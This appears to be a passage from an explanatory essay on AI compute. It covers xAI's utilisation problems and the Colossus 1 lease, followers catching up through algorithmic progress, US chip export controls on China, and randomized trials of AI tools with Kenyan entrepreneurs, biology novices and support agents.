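Human developers differ in the same way. Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, was unusually good at obtaining compute. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that xAI installed about 200 megawatts of cooling at its second large site, Colossus 2, in six months, and says a comparable project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months.

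In spring 2026, press reports of an internal memo suggested that xAI was making poor use of its chips. The Information, citing a person who saw the data, reported that xAI's model FLOP utilisation (MFU) had been about 11% in the preceding weeks and that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives the higher count of 550,000 and compares the 11% with 43–46% at Meta and Google. According to *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a repost of Business Insider's story on the memo, an executive named Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months.

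MFU is the useful arithmetic a cluster performs, divided by the most it could perform in theory:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens processed per second}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 chips is training a model with 100 billion parameters, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each token takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations, so the cluster could in theory process about 1.67 million tokens a second. Its MFU is 40% if it processes 667,000 tokens a second and 11% if it processes 183,000.

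At an MFU of 11%, every chip may be working on the training run, but each spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for results from other chips. No developer gets near 100%. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%, but still called 11% appallingly low. That makes 40% a fairer benchmark than 100%. At 11%, 550,000 chips do about as much useful training as 150,000 similar chips at 40%.

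Even this comparison depends on how xAI calculated the figure. Ceramic, a company that sells AI training technology, says MFU is typically 40% but falls to about 20% for some models trained with less precise arithmetic. The lower precision doubles a chip's theoretical peak, so the same work is a smaller percentage of it. If xAI measured against the higher peak, its 11% would be 22% on the usual measure. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* adds that it is unclear how much of the low figure was due to a lack of demand rather than poor use of busy chips.

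With the same chips and training time, a fall in utilisation from 40% to 11% cuts useful compute by a factor of 3.6. By the Mertens equation, this lowers a score by 0.44 in log-odds, for example from 61% to 50%, which is less than one might expect. The gap in log-odds between a single developer's best and worst models is nearly three times as large.

### Why SpaceX leased out Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits at the same time. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

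Musk's explanation was that training had already moved to Colossus 2. Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who thought no company trying to stay at the frontier would give up so much capacity. But SpaceX still had Colossus 2, where, according to its filing, it was training Grok 5.

Bloomberg later reported a technical reason. According to The Next Web's summary in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had wanted to train its best models across three sites, but ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, more than ten miles away. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, attributes the account to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

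*Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) attributes most of the inefficiency to the mixture of chips, based on an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. Colossus 1 reportedly had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In a large training run, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next one, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones.

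The mixture of chips at Colossus 1 can't by itself explain an MFU of 11%. H100s and H200s have the same peak arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory. If a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site's peak equals that of 250,000 H100s. Running every chip at the H100's pace would reduce this to the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. That would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%. The 11% also seems to refer to all of xAI's chips, more than half of which were not at Colossus 1.

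Software may have been a larger cause. gentic.news relays a claim by SemiAnalysis that xAI's training software, built on a toolkit called JAX, achieved an MFU below 10%, and that xAI replaced it with software of its own. If so, xAI lacked the necessary engineering. It had also lost many experienced people. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had left, and that Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around".

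The lease may have had more to do with customers than with training. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok never had enough users to fill Colossus 1's capacity, while Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. The Next Web reports that Grok's downloads fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. Running a finished model for many users doesn't require hundreds of thousands of chips to work in sync, so the site's technical problems mattered much less to Anthropic. Because Anthropic was short of compute, the chips were worth more to it than to Grok's developer, which had capacity to spare.

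SpaceX kept buying chips, and in September Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that it would add enough to bring its total close to 1.44 million. At an MFU of 11%, that many chips would do as much useful work as about 400,000 chips at 40%. A company with enough money can therefore make up for poor engineering by buying more hardware, but at 11% it needs 3.6 times as many chips as a rival at 40% for the same training run.

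## Can those who are refused access catch up?

SpaceX had more chips than it could use well, whereas Chinese developers have had too few since October 2022, when the United States barred them from buying Nvidia's best ones. Several Chinese developers have still released models about as capable as American ones from less than a year earlier. If a frontier model requires huge amounts of compute, they should have fallen steadily further behind.

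The compute needed to reach any given score falls every year, so refusing someone compute may only delay them. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast the requirement falls and on whether they can learn from whoever reached that score first.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

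$$\text{performance} = f_a\big(f_h(\text{investment})\big)$$

Here $f_h$ is the number of operations a given sum of money buys, and $f_a$ is the performance that algorithms get from those operations. Both improve over time. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

These improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so whoever has the largest budget also moves ahead. In Pilz and colleagues' example, a large developer reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual reaches it last, by which time the large developer has gone much further.

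Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 1, and better algorithms triple what everyone can do with a unit each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its one unit does as much as 100 do today, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

The table multiplies each side's compute by the gain in efficiency. The last column uses the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

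| Years from now | Follower | Leader with constant compute | Leader whose compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 9 | 900 | 22,500 |
| 4.2 | 100 | 10,000 | 8.5 million |

If the leader's compute stays constant, the follower remains 100 times behind even as it reaches the leader's old level. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the gap widens to about 85,000-fold. Growth like that can't last indefinitely, but one year of it widens the gap from 100-fold to 500-fold.

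Cheaper hardware helps a follower with a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites operations per dollar improving by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would shorten the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4. A follower under an embargo may not benefit, because the improvement comes largely from newer chips that it can't buy.

Arriving late matters more for some purposes than for others. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a latecomer to that task loses almost nothing. In financial trading or a court case, the side with a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. For dangerous capabilities, Pilz and colleagues treat the delay before others catch up as time to prepare. A model that helps people break into computers is a threat even if someone else has a better one, but the leader can use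 its better model to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

Their basic model also assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and this kind of secrecy slows followers down.

### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for pre-training halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. It measured how well models predict text, so it missed improvements in the later stages of training.

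*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Its estimate is about sixfold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the least compute needed to match a score falls once someone has reached it, which is closer to the question a follower faces. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

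| Yearly gain | What it measures | Time for a follower with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training compute for a given accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Training compute for a given level across many benchmarks | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | Least compute that matches an earlier model's score, 2023–2025 (median) | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | The same (weighted average) | 1.1 years |

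The catch-up figures are the least reliable. Estimates at individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the author's forecast is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Across that interval, the follower would take between ten months and almost seven years to catch up.

Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the results depended on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, that had used far more compute than they needed. Dropping Grok 3 and one other model reduced the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that he had overstated this problem. He also pointed out that newer models are more likely to be reasoning models, which use more compute to answer each query, so a follower that saves compute on training loses some of that saving every time somebody uses the model.

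Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and guesses at a tenfold yearly gain, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, including data produced by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from and needed only 3% of the compute. Because someone must train the larger model first, the faster rates apply best to followers who can learn from the leader's model, and other followers should probably expect rates nearer the slower ones.

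Followers with very little compute may wait even longer, because algorithms have improved less at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that, for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms could yield only a 20-fold saving in compute, less than the 32-fold gain it credits to hardware. The largest advance it identifies, the switch to the Transformer, saves proportionally more compute in larger runs.

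### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so their lag gives a rough measure of how long a chip shortage holds a developer back. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

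That test is lenient because the open-weight model needed to win only 5% of the simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required it to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

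How far a model appears to be behind the frontier can depend more on the test than on the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

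The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. When tested on 41 software vulnerabilities, it never developed an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the leaders did so for an average of 20. Still, K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which few models had done.

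Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of these results. That is much shorter than the catch-up model would imply from Epoch AI's estimates of each AI model's training compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
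| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The differences in score are well within the margin of error. DeepSeek roughly matched Grok 4 after five months with less than a hundredth of the compute. Even if the compute needed for a given score fell 60-fold a year, a reduction that large would take more than a year. xAI probably used its compute badly, and DeepSeek may have had better methods or learned from other companies' models. In any case, by the end of 2025 a model clearly did not need as much compute as Grok 4 to match its score.

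### Matching a model and matching a company

A developer that can match a rival's model may still lack the compute for most of the rival's other work. According to press reports in November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had each recently obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could repeat the DeepSeek-V3.2 training run in 12 days, the GPT-5 run in about six months, and the Grok 4 run in four years.

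Since most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute will probably discover fewer new methods. It may keep up for years by adopting the leaders' methods and data but still be unable to overtake them.

Serving users also takes compute. Because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, American and European companies can run the model on their own chips, but Moonshot still needs compute to serve its own customers. Prices show little sign of a shortage, but they are weak evidence of how many users a developer could serve. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for two older Anthropic models. A low price may mean that the model needs little compute per answer, or that the developer is selling at a loss.

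The measured lag also leaves out models that closed laboratories haven't released. If an American company uses its best model internally for months, its real lead is longer than any public comparison can show.

### What the United States restricted

The October 2022 controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. They banned chips partly based on how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The United States banned those in October 2023. Nvidia's next Chinese product, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory, which made it much better at running models than at training them. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

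DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report puts the total at about 2.8 million chip-hours. On Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, DeepSeek used about 33% of the chips' theoretical peak, three times the figure press reports gave for xAI. Its engineers wrote code to work around the slow connections between chips, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and designed the model to use only a small share of its parameters for each token.

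DeepSeek's V3 came too early to test the full effect of the export controls, though it is often cited as proof that they failed. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia sold legally to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Chips last for several years, so an export ban has little effect at first on a company that stocked up.

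### What Chinese developers say, and their ways round the controls

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company but money was not. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. That fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that knowledge depends more on scale than mathematical ability does.

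Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much compute. He said they could use much of it to develop the next generation of models, while his team used most of its own to serve existing customers. Companies have a reason to complain if they want more chips or an excuse for coming second, but DeepSeek's statement is more credible because it is about a specific weakness in its own product.

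Those refused access can get round the controls in several ways, including smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, nearly 70 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which was mostly legal until November 2026. The US government then moved to block chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year, so renting abroad was probably a much larger source of compute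 than buying licensed chips. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

Domestic chips are a third source. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run models. A year later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips were cornering the Chinese market. They may be winning customers partly because Beijing limits the competition.

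Chinese developers can also train on rivals' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with millions of Claude's answers. The method reduces the compute a developer needs only because an American company has already used compute to train the original model. Export controls on chips don't prevent this copying.

### China turns down the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity American customers bought.

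*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries of the chips to China as negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. According to James, each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

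About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 24 days. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it was apparently willing to leave them short of compute in the meantime.

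On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That would be only $4,000 each for the reported 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

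Since January, China's chip shortage has been partly Beijing's choice. This makes 2026 a poor year for judging the American controls, because a Chinese developer could now lack chips that Washington was willing to let it buy.

### Did the controls fail?

People who think the controls failed can point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese developers were still within months of the frontier, with a fraction of the compute. The controls also gave those developers a strong reason to use chips efficiently, and gave Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost to Nvidia. The controls failed if their aim was to stop China from having models as good as last year's American ones.

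The other reading is that export controls limited how much computing Chinese developers could do. These developers have released excellent models, but they report having too little compute to do research and serve customers at the same time. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad also cost money and can stop suddenly. On this reading, the controls should be judged against what the same engineers would have done with as many chips as they could afford. They might have caught up with the American laboratories by now, or passed them.

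Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access to chips, and a lag of a few months could mean that the restrictions slowed them or that they made little difference. European developers offer a partial comparison, since they can buy any chip they can pay for. If they trail the frontier by more than Chinese developers do, money, talent or data must matter a great deal too, but that wouldn't show that Chinese developers had enough compute.

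The trend in the lag is more informative. If the controls work with a delay, the lag should grow as old stockpiles wear out and American training runs get larger. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* then put the lag on hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. These changes are small and the methods differ, so there is no clear trend yet.

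Figures on how Chinese companies divide their compute would help more. If the companies turn away customers or cancel experiments for lack of chips, the controls are limiting them even when their best model scores well. If American laboratories succeeded in stopping others from training on their models' outputs and the lag then grew, that would show Chinese developers had been relying on American compute indirectly.

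The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may provide the best test, if the United States enforces it. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on chips abroad, while others mostly use chips at home. Both groups hire from the same pool of engineers and face the same government. If the developers that lose overseas capacity fall behind the others over the next year or two, the shortage of compute slowed them. If they keep pace, they either didn't need the lost capacity or replaced it elsewhere. Only records of the chips they used could show which.

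## What happens when people are given AI tools at random

Researchers can give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group of people and compare them with people who didn't get it. Nobody can do the same with export controls by exempting a random half of China's AI developers. The experiments with AI tools provide evidence on the later steps between access and outcome: whether people who get a tool use it, and whether they do better as a result.

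### What random assignment shows

People who choose to use AI might have done better than others anyway. If a lottery decides who gets a tool, able or ambitious people are equally likely to end up in either group. Any later difference between the groups must then come from access or chance, and chance matters less in larger groups.

A randomized trial of an AI tool measures the effect of *offering* it, because researchers can't make people use it. If only half the people offered the tool ever open it, and the offer has no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who open it is twice the measured effect.

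Researchers also randomize only access to the tools, not people's ability. They can compare how much strong and weak performers gain, but if strong performers gain more, the reason may be their skill or something that tends to come with it, such as savings.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave 322 owners a business adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides served as a placebo because earlier studies had found that people rarely read such material.

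The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI, so the study shouldn't have attracted AI enthusiasts in particular.

Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the lottery and four after it. The study lasted more than five months, but owners got the adviser only after the third survey, in August. Columbia Business School says the researchers tracked the results for roughly two and a half months. If these businesses needed time to reorganise around the adviser, as they would under the productivity J-curve, the trial may have ended too early to show the benefits.

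On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Monthly profits afterwards averaged 25,987 shillings (about $160) among owners with the adviser and 25,699 among those without. But the effect differed between owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the trial and those whose businesses had been doing worse.

| Owners | Estimated effect on revenue and profit | Corrected p-value |
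|---|---|---|
| All | None detectable | 0.32 |
| Weaker half beforehand | Nearly 10% lower | 0.02 |
| Stronger half beforehand | Over 15% higher | 0.09 |

The p-value, corrected here because the researchers ran several tests, is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser did nothing. The loss is therefore better established than the gain, although the gain is larger. A few very successful businesses make the results for the stronger half noisier. The published paper says only that strong performers "may have benefited". The difference between the two halves is more than 0.20 standard deviations, with a corrected p-value of 0.02.

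This is good evidence that the same access had different effects on different people. The researchers measured performance before anyone had the adviser and announced in advance that they would compare the two halves, so they couldn't decide who had ability after seeing who did well. Businesses going through a bad patch often recover on their own, but this should have happened equally with and without the adviser. About 97% of owners completed every survey, and 88% of those offered the adviser sent it at least one message, so the effect of the offer is close to the effect of use.

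However, owners reported their own revenue and profits, and the control group still had access to other AI. According to the study's appendix, 36% of owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says that 80% had never used generative AI. These two figures contradict each other. If the appendix is right, the trial partly compared one AI tool with another and may understate how much access to AI helps or harms.

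Owners who often used ChatGPT didn't gain detectably more from the adviser than other owners. The skill that mattered may therefore have been running a business rather than using AI. That would support the view that skills decide the outcome, because most people can learn to use a chatbot in a few weeks, but learning to run a business takes longer.

### Same advice, different choices

Weaker and stronger performers used the adviser in much the same way. The weaker half sent it an average of 18.7 messages and the stronger half 15.5. The median owner in each half received 15 suggestions, and the topics were similar.

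In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict which half each owner belonged to from the text of their questions. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always picking the larger half. It did no better when predicting from the adviser's answers. The researchers concluded that the difference lay in which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out.

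Weaker performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report discounts or advertising. Both can easily lose money. If a shop makes a profit of 20 on an item it sells for 100 and cuts the price to 90, it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Stronger performers more often described changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

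Two conversations in the appendix illustrate the difference. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell. The adviser's suggestions included other dairy products, and the seller tried yoghurt and cheese, but couldn't find a reliable supplier and got poor feedback from customers. The owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, from the stronger half, argued with the adviser, writing that unusual dishes might cost too much for local customers. The owner later tried out a special menu, asked whether to change everything, and pointed out that passengers passing through might not give reliable feedback.

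The researchers chose these conversations as examples, and their explanation is much less secure than their profit figures. About 55% of stronger performers without the adviser reported discounts or advertising, slightly more than the 53% of weaker performers with it. Since discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, the explanation requires that they were bad for these weaker performers in particular, which the researchers' analysis of the text doesn't show.

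The explanation has also changed. In the February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but later versions found that weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions.

Money may also have played a part. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, and a more profitable business can afford that more easily. A weaker performer might recognise the best suggestion and still choose a discount because it costs nothing upfront.

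### When access does harm

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that access would turn a failure into a success. The simple formula for it assumes that access never turns a success into a failure, which the Kenyan losses contradict.

Suppose success means raising profits, and 40 of every 100 owners succeed whether or not their group has the adviser. The formula gives

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{0.40 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0$$

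If the success rate is 40% both with and without the adviser, the adviser may still help some owners who would otherwise fail. Among 100 owners, it might rescue 10 of the 60 who would have failed and ruin 10 of the 40 who would have succeeded. The true probability of sufficiency would then be 10/60, or 17%. Without the assumption that access harms nobody, these success rates are compatible with any probability of sufficiency from 0 to 67%.

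Splitting the owners by earlier performance can raise the lower bound on sufficiency. Suppose the adviser raises the number of successes from 25 to 30 among 50 stronger performers and lowers it from 15 to 10 among 50 weaker ones. The total is still 40, but the adviser must have caused at least five people to succeed who would otherwise have failed, and at least five to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Sufficiency is now at least 5/60, or about 8%.

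The weaker Kenyan businesses earned less than they would have without the adviser. These losses also don't fit the simplest version of Toyama's amplification thesis, in which more access never leaves anyone worse off.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without frontier AI models. Both groups could use the internet. On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

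A difference of one success could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if access had raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 20%. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is another reason for caution.

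People could quote this trial on either side, since it is fair to say both that AI made no significant difference and that it probably helped. The trial does not show that AI doesn't help novices, because a trial can fail to detect an effect that exists.

### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during the chat, which agents could edit or ignore.

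Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. In the version Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in 2025, the best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Managers chose which agents got the tool first, rather than assigning it at random, because the supplier could train only a few agents each week and the company had a limited budget. The agents they chose solved 2.0 problems per hour before they got the tool and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never got it averaged 1.7. Simply comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would have overstated the tool's effect, because part of that gap existed beforehand.

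Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared how much agents improved after getting the tool with how much others improved over the same months. They fitted this equation, where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual level, $\delta_t$ is whatever affected everyone that month, such as the tax season, and $X_{it}$ is the agent's experience. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the effect of access, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Agents who got the tool improved by 0.5 problems per hour, from 2.0 to 2.5. A 15% gain on 2.0 is 0.3, so the other 0.2 presumably came from causes such as growing experience.

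This method assumes that, without the tool, the agents who got it would have improved at the same pace as those who didn't. A lottery would make that assumption much safer. If managers chose agents who were already improving quickly, the estimate includes progress they would have made anyway. Employees of the tool's supplier said that managers were mainly trying not to leave any team short of staff. The estimated gains were also similar for agents who got the tool early and late. This makes the assumption more believable, but the 15% estimate is still less certain than it would be after a lottery.

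The tool probably narrowed the gap because it passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developer trained it on past conversations and flagged those handled by top performers. Once weaker agents had the tool, they began to write more like stronger ones. Agents also apparently learned from it, because when the software broke down, those who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

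Access supplied some of the missing skill here, which is a problem for the view that skills decide the outcome independently of access. But that skill came from the company's best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these agents began following the suggestions more closely, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they contribute fewer ideas of their own, there will be less good material for training later versions of the tool.

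### Why access widened one gap and narrowed another

The two workplace studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results.

| | Kenyan businesses | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Anything involved in running a business | Solving one customer's problem |
| Who filters the advice | The owner | Largely the developer, through training |
| When the user learns whether it worked | Often after weeks | Often during the chat |
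| Result measured | Revenue and profit | Problems solved per hour |
| Who gained most | Stronger performers | Weaker performers |

Otis and colleagues stress the nature of the task. When an adviser offers ideas about a whole business, some will suit it and others will do damage, so the result depends on which ones the owner picks. Suppose a suitable idea raises profit by 20% and an unsuitable one lowers it by 10%. If $q$ is the chance that the owner acts on a suitable idea, the expected change in profit, in per cent, is

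$$20q - 10(1-q) = 30q - 10$$

An owner who chooses well 80% of the time gains 14%, while one who chooses well 10% of the time loses 7%. Owners who choose well less than a third of the time lose more than they gain from using the adviser.

In customer support, most of the tool's suggestions are presumably at least adequate, so even an agent who accepts all of them does reasonably well. The best agents gain little because they already know most of what the tool suggests, and they sometimes replace their own answer with a worse one. Judgement can therefore help weak performers reject bad ideas and strong performers recognise when they know better.

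Support agents also benefit from faster feedback than shop owners get. A support chat lasts about 40 minutes, and by the end the agent often knows whether a suggestion worked. Managers discuss performance with each agent every week. A shop owner who cuts prices may need weeks to tell whether profits fell because of the discount or a bad month, and nobody else checks the decision.

In their customer-support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments on professional writing, a law exam and management consulting in which AI also helped weaker performers most. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 improved work on tasks within its abilities but could make it worse on tasks outside them.

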